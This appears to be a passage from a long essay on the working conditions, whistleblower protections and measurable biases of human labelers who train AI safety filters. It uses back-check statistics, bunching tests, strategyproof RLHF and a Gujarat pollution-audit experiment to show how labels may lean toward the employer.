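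A vendor's own study is more reassuring. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at TaskUs while the company gave them resilience training. All six authors work at TaskUs. Secondary traumatic stress (trauma symptoms from witnessing other people's suffering) stayed at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50. Burnout rose by about one point.

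TaskUs sells moderation, so it has a stake in finding that moderators can do the work safely. The study also had no comparison group, and 180 of the 311 moderators did not complete the third survey. Savio and colleagues don't know whether those people had quit, joined too late or declined to answer. Judging by the published averages, the 180 were already more burned out at the second survey, averaging about 19.4 points against 17.7 for the others, so the final results may leave out some of the people who were doing worst. The results also can't show how many moderators quit because of the work. Spence and DeMarco cite research in which burnout drove volunteer moderators to leave, but they didn't measure resignations among paid moderators.

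Red teamers, or adversarial testers, play the attacker as well as reading harmful output, for example by adopting the coded language of white supremacists. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue that playing this role carries its own risks. They cite interviews in which red teamers described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment. People in that experiment showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a virtual learner, even though they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker when she appeared only as text. However, red teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. The evidence makes the risk plausible but doesn't show how common the harm is.

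Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) reports that workers who sued Scale AI said they had to converse with a chatbot about questions such as "How to poison a person?" Scale AI declined to comment on the cases, but said that it always warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline.

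### Whether distress changes a label

Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours a day in Kenya annotating pornography for an AI data company. He told 404 Media that he eventually felt nothing when he saw someone naked (Koebler, *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, 2026). Moderators in research that Spence and DeMarco cite also described desensitization and detachment.

A numb labeler might miss harms because the hundredth threat looks ordinary. A distressed one might flag too much because everything looks threatening, or might flag an item after one line to avoid reading the rest. These are guesses, since Spence and DeMarco, Savio and colleagues, and Pendse and colleagues all deal with wellbeing but don't compare anyone's distress with the accuracy of their decisions. The closest evidence in these papers is self-reported. A third of the moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey thought the company's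 wellbeing service had made them more productive.

A developer could test whether graphic material changes labelers' judgment by staggering their start dates. Suppose 80 new labelers agree to work on graphic material. Half, chosen at random, begin in the first month, and the rest begin in the second. At the end of the first month, all 80 judge the same 200 borderline items, none of them graphic. If the early group misses more harms or wrongly blocks more items than chance would explain, a month of exposure has probably changed their judgment. TaskUs rejected a control group because it didn't want to withhold support from people at risk. A staggered start avoids that problem because everyone gets the same support and only the start date differs. The test would miss slower changes, since the second group starts the same work a month later.

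The harm to labelers is reason enough to protect them, whatever the test finds. Some protections are easy to provide. Savio and colleagues cite experiments in which blurring or filtering images reduced negative feelings while the work stayed efficient, so a labeling tool can blur images by default and let labelers reveal what they need to see to make a decision.

To keep counselling confidential, counsellors should work for an outside provider and report nothing about individuals to the vendor or the developer. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, 31% of moderators had at least some concern about the confidentiality of the wellbeing service, and those people were more distressed. Moderators who used the service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but their general distress was not significantly different.

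Labelers also need to be able to stop without losing pay or points, just as they should lose neither for answering "cannot tell". Scale AI says its workers can stop. But skipping items can affect the labels. If the people most disturbed by graphic threats keep skipping them, the people least disturbed will judge them. The vendor should record how often each labeler skips items and spread the skipped items across many labelers.

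### When checkers come under pressure

*The Trauma Floor*, Casey Newton's 2019 article for The Verge, describes a Facebook moderation site in Phoenix run by the vendor Cognizant. Facebook's accuracy target was 95%. Quality checkers rechecked a sample of each moderator's decisions, and moderators could lose their jobs over a few errors in a week. One former checker said he started bringing a gun to work after moderators he had marked down confronted him in the parking lot and threatened to beat him up.

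That is one man's account of one site, and most checkers will never face anything like it. But a checker whose marks decide whether a colleague keeps a job has a reason to overlook borderline errors. Scores then rise even though the labels haven't improved, and the developer sees only the scores.

Checkers can also have too much authority. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which firms gave quality analysts more credibility than moderators, even when the moderators knew more about the subject. Hiding the names of labelers and checkers from each other helps with both problems, as does sending disputed marks to someone who supervises neither. A labeler should not lose their job because of one checker's marks alone.

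### How insecure work discourages objections

GlobalLogic, the vendor whose raters work on Gemini, fired Ricardo Levario in February 2025. He led a team of "super-raters" and had circulated a union survey about pay and working conditions. Levario said the company then introduced a new policy for its internal forums, deleted posts about working conditions and fired him for breaking it (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*). The Alphabet Workers Union complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces employees' right to act together. The union also shared a recording in which a manager encourages staff to "share memes" but calls pay and benefits "more of a one-on-one thing".

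More job losses followed that year. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reported that more than 200 contract workers had been dismissed. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that two other workers had filed complaints with the labor board, and that Levario said he was dismissed days after filing a whistleblower complaint. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors are the employers and are responsible for working conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

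The order of events doesn't prove that the complaints caused the dismissals, and none of the reported disputes concerned a safety label. The disputes still matter for labels because a rater who has seen a colleague lose his job after a pay survey has little reason to think that criticizing the customer's rules is safer. The union said in its filing that Levario's dismissal had "resulted in a chill" among his colleagues.

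Even a small risk can keep people quiet. Suppose an objection carries a 2% chance of losing the job, and finding another takes eight weeks. At $435 a week, the median in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, the expected cost is

0.02 × 8 × $435 ≈ $70

The labeler pays that to correct a rule whose errors fall mostly on strangers.

Short contracts make it riskier for labelers to object, because the employer can decline to renew them. Tighanimine and colleagues helped five content moderators who had worked for the vendors Sama and Teleperformance use European data protection law to request their records, and obtained employment documents for four. Sama had renewed one worker's contract for a year at a time, then for a single week, then for three months. One of the five said that raising concerns carried no weight and risked termination. The workers never received their evaluation scores or an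 explanation of how the company calculated them, so a moderator whose contract ended after an objection couldn't show that their work had been good.

We can't tell what is typical from five people, all of whom had already spoken publicly about their conditions. But the documents are strong evidence of what these contracts contained, because the companies supplied them. Sama had earlier made 24 policy changes while the research group Fairwork was assessing it, and had committed to using one-year contracts by default or matching each contract to the length of its project.

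Tighanimine and colleagues write that Scale AI left Kenya and Nigeria without warning its workers or paying them. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), an investigation by the Dutch nonprofit SOMO, traces much of the job insecurity on such platforms to their customers. According to Dias's summary of the findings in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia used at least 30 data work platforms between them, and a single technology company accounted for 48% of one vendor's profits. The customers spread their work over several vendors, so they can leave any of them. A vendor that depends on one such customer will hesitate to tell it that the labelers think a rule is dangerous.

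Amazon told SOMO that it works with suppliers to strengthen protections for workers. Appen said that it introduced fair pay rates in 2025 and offers counselling. Scale AI said that contributors "choose when and how much they work". In Dias's account, none of the companies said what happens to someone who objects.

### What confidentiality clauses cover

Developers have good reason to keep secret the attacks that work against their safeguards, but the two Sama agreements that Tighanimine and colleagues obtained cover much more. They prevent workers from sharing information about employees and anything related to the company's operations, which in practice includes hours, tasks and performance standards. This duty of secrecy lasts for five years after the worker leaves, and the company can ask a court to order a former worker to stay silent.

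Appen's terms prohibit workers from discussing confidential information in groups or chats outside the company's channels, according to Dias. She found Brazilian workers using such groups to get help with tasks. This can spread mistakes or guesses about what the customer wants, so a developer has good reason to care where labelers get advice. But it would do better to answer their questions than to forbid them to ask each other.

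A confidentiality agreement for safety labeling can list what is secret, such as the items, the attack methods and the parts of the rules that would help someone evade a filter. It should also say that nothing in it stops a labeler from discussing pay, hours or scores, or from taking a concern to a regulator, lawyer, doctor or union.

### Which whistleblower laws reach a contractor

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the US law written most directly for this industry. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing covered employees who report certain dangers, and from using contracts to stop them. The report must concern a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, according to the text on FindLaw. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to death or serious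 injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, so a clause that lets chatbots flirt with children wouldn't qualify.

Most labelers wouldn't qualify either. The law excludes contractors, and employees whose work doesn't address critical safety incidents, as Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* points out. Early drafts covered contractors, according to the San Francisco Public Press, but the final amendment narrowed the protection to company employees.

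California's general whistleblower law also covers only employees, and protects only reports of legal violations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* contrasts it with New York's law, which is broader on both points. A rater on GlobalLogic's payroll may be called a Google contractor but is an employee of GlobalLogic. California's general law should therefore stop GlobalLogic from retaliating against that rater for reporting a violation, but a freelancer on a labelling platform has no such employer.

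The European Union's whistleblower directive protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, although artificialintelligenceact.eu warned that some member states might be late in applying this. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes an EU online reporting tool that people professionally connected to providers of general-purpose AI models, including contractors, can use anonymously.

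| Law | Does it cover contract labelers? | What the report must concern |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | A catastrophic risk or a breach of the act |
| California's general law | Only as employees of a vendor | A violation of the law |
| New York's general law | Yes | A violation of the law or a substantial public danger |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act |

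Most of these laws do little for a labeler who thinks a rule is too lenient, because the rule breaks no law. US employees also have a right to discuss pay and working conditions, but that helps with a different kind of complaint. If they are fired for exercising that right, the labor board can order reinstatement and back pay but not punitive damages. Protection for everyday objections to labels therefore has to come from the contract between the developer and the vendor.

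### Build a channel that labelers can afford to use

Suppose a labeler would block the venom question, but the rules allow it. The labeler records "no violation", as the rules require, and files a separate objection of two or three sentences. Time spent writing the objection is paid. If the labeler had already flagged the item and lost points, the vendor suspends the penalty until someone rules on the objection. When an objection succeeds, everyone who lost points under the same clause gets them back, including labelers who were too cautious to object themselves.

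A labeler's objection should go to someone outside the project who has no launch date to meet or contract to renew, not to a team leader at the vendor. That person can pass the argument to the owner of the labelling rules without naming the labeler. Full anonymity is safer for the labeler, but then nobody can restore a lost score or notice a dismissal, so labelers should be able to choose whether to give their names. If the vendor doesn't tell its labelers who the developer is, an outside firm can receive the objections.

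SB 53 already requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees and to give the person reporting monthly updates, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Nothing obvious prevents a developer from opening the same channel to its vendors' labelers and to concerns about less catastrophic harms.

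The labeler should get a written answer explaining whether the rule will change and why. The EU's tool confirms receipt within seven working days and normally gives feedback within three months, according to eucrim. Three months is too long for a labeling rule, since the developer may have retrained the filter by then. Two weeks is reasonable for most objections, and the answer should go in the log of rule changes.

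The developer's contract with the vendor should forbid the vendor from dismissing labelers, cutting their hours or letting their contracts lapse because they objected. Motives are hard to prove, so the developer should also check whether labelers who object lose their work more often than comparable colleagues. Suppose 12 labelers object in a quarter, and three months later 4 of them have lost their work, compared with 10% of comparable colleagues. If objecting made no difference, four or more of the 12 would lose their work less than 3% of the time. This result justifies asking the vendor for the file on each of the four, though it doesn't prove retaliation. The developer should also ask the vendor about any quarter with no objections, because some labelers will probably disagree with the rules for borderline cases.

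Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which had about 800 members in October 2025, was then preparing a code of conduct calling on the major labelling platforms to improve conditions. Koebler reported in March 2026 that the association was also campaigning for better pay and mental health services and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. A code binds only the platforms that accept it, but a developer can write the same terms into its vendor contracts and let an association like this one help choose who receives labelers' objections.

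## Measure whether the labels lean toward the employer

A vendor's labelers may file no objections because they agree with the rules, or because they have learned to label the way the customer likes. The most direct way to find out is a back-check, in which a second person judges a randomly chosen item without seeing the first label.

### Draw the items and hide the first answer

Back-checkers, who label some of the items a second time, need to be paid by someone other than whoever pays the labelers. Their conditions should otherwise be the same, including the labeling rules and the time allowed for each item. They don't see who first labeled an item, what answer that person gave, or why the item was chosen for checking, and the labelers don't know which of their items will be checked.

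The sample has to include items that the labelers passed, because a team that rechecks only flagged items will find wrongful blocks but no missed harms. When harm is rare, a simple random sample wastes effort, since 1,000 items from traffic that is 2% harmful contain only about 20 harmful ones. The team can sample more heavily from borderline subjects if it chooses items at random within each subject and weights the results by each subject's share of real traffic before reporting an overall figure.

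The team should write down which way it expects the labels to lean before anyone sees the results. The employer's interest can reverse within months, as Anthropic's did over Fable 5's biology filter, so someone who picks the direction afterwards can find a commercial motive for any imbalance.

### Compare the two kinds of disagreement

Suppose back-checkers judge 1,000 items from a batch with a lot of borderline material, with these invented results:

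| | Back-checker: harmful | Back-checker: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler: harmful | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Labeler: safe | 90 | 710 | 800 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

If both groups made mistakes at the same rates and favored neither answer, the 130 disagreements would split about evenly. Here only the back-checker saw harm in 90 items, and only the labeler saw it in 40. The net lean is the difference as a share of all the items:

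net lean = (90 − 40) ÷ 1,000 = 5 percentage points toward passing

A different sample would give a slightly different figure. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(90 + 40 − (90 − 40)² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 2.2 percentage points

so the lean plausibly lies between 2.8 and 7.2 points. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, asks whether chance could explain the imbalance:

(90 − 40)² ÷ (90 + 40) = 19.2

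If neither direction were more likely, this statistic would exceed 3.84 5% of the time and reach 19.2 about once in 86,000 samples. The statistic is the square of the figure that the fixed-set test used for flipped labels. It excludes the 870 items on which the two sides agreed, because an agreement can't favor either direction. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the formula and compares several versions of the test.

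Labelers passed 90 of the 250 items that back-checkers called harmful, or 36%. Most of that 36% would appear even without a lean. If the 130 disagreements had split evenly, 65 to 65, labelers would still have passed 65 of 225 such items, or 29%. It is fairer to compare the 36% with the share of labelers' harmful items that back-checkers passed, which was 40 of 200, or 20%. Without a lean, the two percentages would match.

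With this much disagreement, about 400 items give a developer an 80% chance of detecting a five-point lean. A two-point lean takes about 2,550.

The margin of error assumes that the items are 1,000 independent decisions. If 20 labelers made 50 each, one person with odd habits could account for a large part of the 90, and the true uncertainty would be larger. The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap. The analyst draws 20 names at random from the 20 labelers, allowing repeats, and recomputes the lean from those people's items. Doing this a thousand times shows how much the lean varies.

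### Why agreement rates hide it

The same table gives an agreement rate of 87%, which most managers would accept. A more careful manager would ask how much of that agreement is luck, and compute Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Labelers called 20% of the items harmful and back-checkers 25%. Two people who flagged items at random at those rates would agree on 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 65% of them. The actual agreement was 87%, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) = 0.63. On a widely used scale, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement.

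Kappa barely changes when the same 130 disagreements split differently:

| Only the back-checker saw harm | Only the labeler saw harm | Agreement | Kappa | Net lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 65 | 87% | 0.627 | 0 points |
| 90 | 40 | 87% | 0.629 | 5 points |
| 130 | 0 | 87% | 0.636 | 13 points |

The chance-corrected agreement score rises slightly as the lean grows. Two groups that flag different shares of the items would agree less often by chance, so the same rate of agreement produces a higher score.

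Kappa also depends on how common harm is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two examiners judged whether dogs' eyes were fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly every eye passed. When the researchers rearranged the data so that about half the eyes failed, but kept the same seven disagreements, kappa was 0.77. A developer that ranks its vendors by kappa may therefore be ranking them by how much harmful material each one received.

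Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting other figures alongside kappa, including the bias index, which is another name for the net lean. They also describe measuring agreement separately for each category. In the worked example, agreement is 71% for "harmful" and 92% for "safe", so the overall 87% comes mostly from the easy items.

### There is no meter to read

An inspector can check a garage's emissions test by measuring the exhaust, but there is no comparable measurement of whether an answer about snake venom would help a poisoner. The back-checker's verdict is therefore another opinion, and a developer can reasonably ask why it should count for more than the labeler's.

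In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on labeling projects. Most teams relied on agreement between labelers, which concerns reliability (whether a measurement repeats) rather than validity (whether it captures the right thing). Labelers can agree because they all misread the same instruction. By that standard, a back-check doesn't establish validity either.

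But a developer can learn whether the employer affects the labels without knowing the correct label for each item. It can take one pool of trained labelers, randomly assign half to be paid by an outside organization, and give both halves the same items, so that the halves differ only in who pays them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman split the auditors in their experiment in a similar way, though the cases were invented. If the two halves' labels differ by five points and chance is an unlikely explanation, the ​difference in who pays caused the gap, whichever half is more accurate.

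Comparing the two halves won't reveal a lean toward the company if the developer has already dropped the people who disagreed with it, because both halves then come from a pool that favors the company. A third group recruited by someone else would reveal it, but that group will also differ in training and outlook, so a gap between it and the others is harder to interpret.

Some parts of a safety label can be checked against fairly objective evidence. A toxicologist can check a dose against a reference work, and an engineer can run the exploit code in an answer to see whether it works. Harvey and colleagues also describe predictive validity, meaning whether labels predict what they should. For example, a developer could check whether abuse investigations later involve accounts whose requests labelers had passed. A labeler's employer can't explain such cases away, but they are too few and too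 selective to replace a back-check.

### Telling a lean from inconsistency

Suppose the back-checkers were outsiders and the net lean is five points. The lean may arise simply because the labelers are less consistent than the back-checkers. Inconsistency can tilt results as well as blur them, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They reanalyzed PluriHarms, a public dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, and looked for pairs of prompts with nearly the same meaning. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for the same kind of sabotage in different technical wording.

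The more inconsistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. A developer that wants fewer blocked prompts could therefore get them by using inconsistent raters, even if nobody is trying to please it.

The scale may explain part of this, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering out these raters would produce a better model. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological measures predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so the developer has to measure it in the raters' work instead of screening for it in advance.

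Repeating the judgments can help separate a lean from inconsistency. After a month, the labelers and back-checkers judge the 130 disputed items again, mixed in with others so that nobody recognizes them. Suppose both people repeat their answers in 60 of the 90 cases where only the back-checker saw harm, and in 20 of the 40 where only the labeler did. The net lean among these repeated disagreements is (60 − 20) ÷ 1,000 = 4 points, so inconsistency accounts for about one of the original five. If the repeated disagreements had split evenly, there would be little evidence of a lean.

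Both the labelers and the back-checkers have to repeat their work, so that random mistakes can be removed from both sets of labels. Most of the items are safe, so a back-checker who makes random mistakes will wrongly flag more items than they wrongly pass. If only the labelers' mistakes are removed, the back-checkers' mistakes will make the labelers look biased toward the employer.

Hardly anyone runs such repeats. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported checking whether labelers agreed with themselves. One of their interviewees asked, "Like, check over your own work?" Even when researchers do run them, repeats won't expose a labeler who always answers "safe" or always reads "harmful" as "illegal".

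### Telling a lean from fatigue and from values

Tired labelers also tend to pass items, which is a lean in which the employer has no part. But fatigue should affect all subjects, while loyalty should matter most where the employer has something at stake. Say that 400 of the 1,000 items concern biology and coding, where users have complained about blocks, and that the disagreements split like this:

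| Items | Only the back-checker saw harm | Only the labeler saw harm | Net lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 on subjects with complaints | 60 | 15 | 11.3 points |
| 600 on other subjects | 30 | 25 | 0.8 points |

Fatigue alone probably wouldn't produce this. The comparison is fair only if the two sets are about equally hard, because an employer's wishes and confusion both have more influence on borderline items. The team should match the sets for difficulty before looking at the labels, for example by how often outside specialists disagree about the items in each set.

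Differences in values are harder to separate from the employer's influence. A labeler may think that strangers deserve detailed chemistry answers, and a back-checker may disagree, without money influencing either of them. It helps to ask both people the factual question separately from the verdict, as Coyne's division of fact from policy suggests. If they agree that an answer would give a poisoner some help and differ only over whether to block it, the owner of the labelling rules has a policy dispute to settle. If the people paid by the developer see less danger in the same text, the employer's wishes may have influenced how they read the facts, though a difference in expertise could produce the same result.

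Harvey and colleagues list five sources of bad labels: mistakes, ambiguous instructions, items that don't contain enough information, subjective judgment, and the wrong kind of labeler. Each has its own remedy. They cite research on managers who treated every disagreement as a mistake and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although so much disagreement more likely came from unclear instructions or impossible items. A developer that treats every imbalance as disloyalty would also punish labelers for problems they didn't cause.

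### Back-checkers have interests too

Whoever pays the back-checkers also has preferences. A biosecurity group may hire people who are too quick to see a weapons risk, and a research charity may hire people who want the filters removed. A sponsor with no view is probably impossible to find, so a developer can use two back-check groups with opposing interests.

Suppose a patients' organization that wants more biology questions answered pays one group of back-checkers, and a biosecurity organization pays another. Of the same 1,000 items, the company's labelers flag 200 as harmful, the patients' group flags 230 and the biosecurity group flags 310. The labelers are more lenient than even the group paid by an opponent of blocking, so the company can't easily blame the difference on hostile back-checkers. If the patients' group flagged 75 items that the labelers didn't, and the labelers flagged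 45 that the patients' group didn't, McNemar's statistic is 7.5, and chance would produce a value at least that large less than 1% of the time.

If the patients' group had flagged only 180, the labelers would have fallen between the two, and we could conclude much less from the result. Either sponsor can move the midpoint by hiring more extreme people, so we can't treat it as the correct count.

The items on which the opposed groups agree are more useful. Suppose both groups call 190 items harmful and 650 safe, and the labelers passed 50 of the harmful items and flagged 12 of the safe ones. Random slips would have produced more wrongful flags than misses, since there are over three times as many safe items, so this result is strong evidence of leniency. These counts probably understate the lean, because the items both groups agree on are the clearer ones, where an employer's wishes have the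 least effect.

With three or more groups, a statistician can also fit a latent class model, which treats the true answer as unknown and estimates each group's error rates from the pattern of agreement. Kowalska and colleagues recommend such models when the question is accuracy. The simple versions assume that the groups' errors are independent given the true answer. If all the groups share the same lean, the model's estimate of the true answer will lean that way too.

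### Look for results that bunch under a limit

A developer that can't afford a second judge can still search its existing labels for suspicious patterns. One appears wherever a score has to clear a limit. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied New York's high school exit exams, which teachers at a student's own school used to grade. Scores ran from 0 to 100, and the main passing marks were 55 and 65. Few students scored just below these marks, and far too many scored at or just above them.

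To measure the gap, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the scores farther from the passing marks and used it to estimate how many students should have scored near them. By this estimate, teachers raised about 44% of the scores that would have fallen just short between 2004 and 2010. The bunching fell by about 80% when the state stopped schools from rescoring narrow failures in 2011, and disappeared the next year, when teachers from other schools took over the grading. Results reported by inspectors and auditors show a similar pattern. *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, by Pierce and Snyder, found that vehicle emissions results drop off sharply at the legal limit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that pollution auditors in Gujarat reported plants just under the standard when true emissions were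 typically higher.

This test needs a severity score, because yes-or-no labels can't bunch. Suppose labelers rate severity from 0 to 100 and the developer blocks anything at 70 or above. The curve predicts 200 items from 70 to 74, but labelers scored only 110 items in that range and 90 more than expected from 65 to 69. About 45% of the items that belonged just above the limit were scored just below it.

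A spike at 70 can also have an innocent cause, since people like round numbers. The best check is to move the limit and see whether the spike moves with it. When the state in Pierce and Snyder's study tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

Bunching doesn't show why scores were changed. Dee and colleagues found that performance pay and school ratings didn't explain the inflated scores, and concluded that many teachers were trying to help their students. The test also misses bias that isn't concentrated near the limit. For example, a labeler who takes five points off every item leaves no gap there.

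A developer can run the same test on the quality scores that a vendor reports. If the contract requires 95% accuracy and a great many labelers score just over 95%, the checkers may be overlooking errors, or labelers who know the pass mark may be working just hard enough to clear it. New York's students couldn't aim that precisely, because only the graders had the chart that converted raw points into final scores.

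### Look at launches and at other clients

Pressure on a developer's labelers often changes on a known date, most obviously a launch, and the labels may change with it. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, by Barahona, Montero and Skorin, reports that misreporting in Chile's vehicle inspections appeared as soon as the government let inspection companies compete.

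A falling rate of "harmful" labels before a launch proves little by itself, because the items may have changed. The developer needs a comparison, such as labelers at the same vendor working on a product with no launch due. Suppose the launch team normally flags 20% of items and flags 15% in the last two weeks, while the other team goes from 18% to 17%. The shift linked to the launch is

(20 − 15) − (18 − 17) = 4 percentage points

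Chance would produce a shift this large about one time in ten with 1,000 items in each of the four groups, but less than one time in a thousand with 4,000 in each. Flags could also fall as launch approaches because the model has become safer, so it is better to mix a fixed batch of old answers into both teams' work.

A third pattern can be measured only among labelers who serve more than one client. In *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, Pierce and Snyder (2008) analyzed more than three million vehicle emissions tests, including many by inspectors who worked at several stations. For each inspector, they estimated how lenient a station was from its other inspectors' results, adjusting for each car's make, age and mileage. Inspectors who moved between stations shifted toward the local pass rate almost immediately. They kept some habits of their own, and those who did the most tests shifted least.

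Nobody assigned the inspectors or the cars at random, so a lenient station may also have had cleaner cars in ways the records don't show. A labelling vendor can avoid this problem by taking 200 items that two clients' rules treat alike and randomly choosing which client's name each labeler sees with each item. If the same people pass more items under the name of the client known to dislike blocks, the client is the likely cause. A developer can't run this test alone, because it sees only its own items and the other client has to consent.

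These tests depend on records that developers often lack. Feedback data often include the time of each judgment but don't reliably identify who made it, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). A vendor contract should require the record of each judgment to include the time, the client, the version of the rules and a stable code for the labeler. Using a code can keep the labeler's name from the developer.

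### Labelers who misreport on purpose

A labeler may also lie to steer the model for an employer, a competitor or a cause. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) works out how much damage one such labeler can do when a developer learns from many labelers' preferences and tries to satisfy them on average.

A version of their simplest example has two labelers and two possible answers. One labeler cares only about detail and the other only about caution. Answer A scores 0.5 on each quality. Answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on caution. If both labelers are honest, A has a total value of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and B has 0.75, so the system learns to give A. If the first labeler pretends to dislike caution as much as they like detail, their reported value for A falls to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A's total then falls to 0.5, and B wins. The first labeler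 gains 0.25 by lying, while the second labeler's value falls from 0.5 to 0.

In the worst case, a single liar among any number of labelers can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming a strong preference about a feature that none of the labelers, including the liar, really cares about.

A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible result in the worst case, so with five labelers it may achieve only a fifth. This follows from a classic voting theorem, under which a rule that nobody can manipulate must either let one fixed voter decide or always choose between the same two options. Both kinds of rule can ignore what nearly everyone wants.

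The compromise is to estimate each labeler's preferences separately and take the median weight for each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose three labelers put the weight of caution at 0, 1 and 1. If the first claims −1, the average drops from 0.67 to 0.33, but the median stays at 1. A labeler can still gain slightly by lying because the estimates are imperfect, but the maximum gain halves each time the number of judgments per labeler quadruples. The guarantee assumes that preferences are a simple weighted sum of known features, that the model can trade those features off freely, and that each labeler has judged a wide enough range of answers.

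Taking the median label does little to correct a lean toward the employer. It protects a mostly honest group from a few liars, but when three labelers in five lean toward the company, the median does too. The theory also assumes that labelers care what the model ends up doing, while most probably care more about their pay. The worst case is rare, since one person among thousands seldom judges enough items on a neglected feature to have much effect on it. But Kleine Buening and colleagues show that it is possible, which is a good reason to cap any one person's share of the labels on a narrow subject.

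Breaking the back-check down by labeler may reveal a single labeler who is lying. Suppose one of the 20 labelers disagrees with the back-checkers on 8 of 50 items, and on 7 of those 8 only the back-checker called the item harmful. With so few disagreements, the choice of test matters. The traditional exact test gives p = .070, while the mid-p version, which Fagerland and colleagues recommend, gives .039. But even if all 20 labelers are honest, there is about an even chance that at least one will fall below .05 by luck. The right response is to draw another 100 of that person's items and give them to a judge who doesn't know why they were chosen.

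## Let someone else assign, pay and check the reviewers

A back-check can reveal bias, but the labelers still depend on the company whose wishes may have caused it. Economists have tested the effect of removing that dependence, though on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The auditors' job was much like a labeler's, because they compared a plant's emissions with a written limit, and the plant, which wanted to pass, paid them.

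### How plants bought clean reports

From 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had to send Gujarat's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and sampled the waste water and the air from the boilers.

On paper, the safeguards were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for an inaccurate report and void that auditor's reports on other plants too.

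The low prices of audits suggest that the safeguards weren't working. Duflo and colleagues found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. They estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plants told them that some reports sold for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably making up some of their readings.

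### Four changes at once

In 2009, working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues put a random half of 473 plants under new terms for two years. The terms had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits.
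- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors who came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reports with independent measurements in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported about 85% of readings within the limit, but the colleges found 56%, so auditors had falsely passed about 29% of all readings. For boiler dust, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59%.

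Under the new terms, the gap between auditors and colleges shrank from 29 points to about 5. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still reported 39% of the dust readings in a narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges found only 14%.

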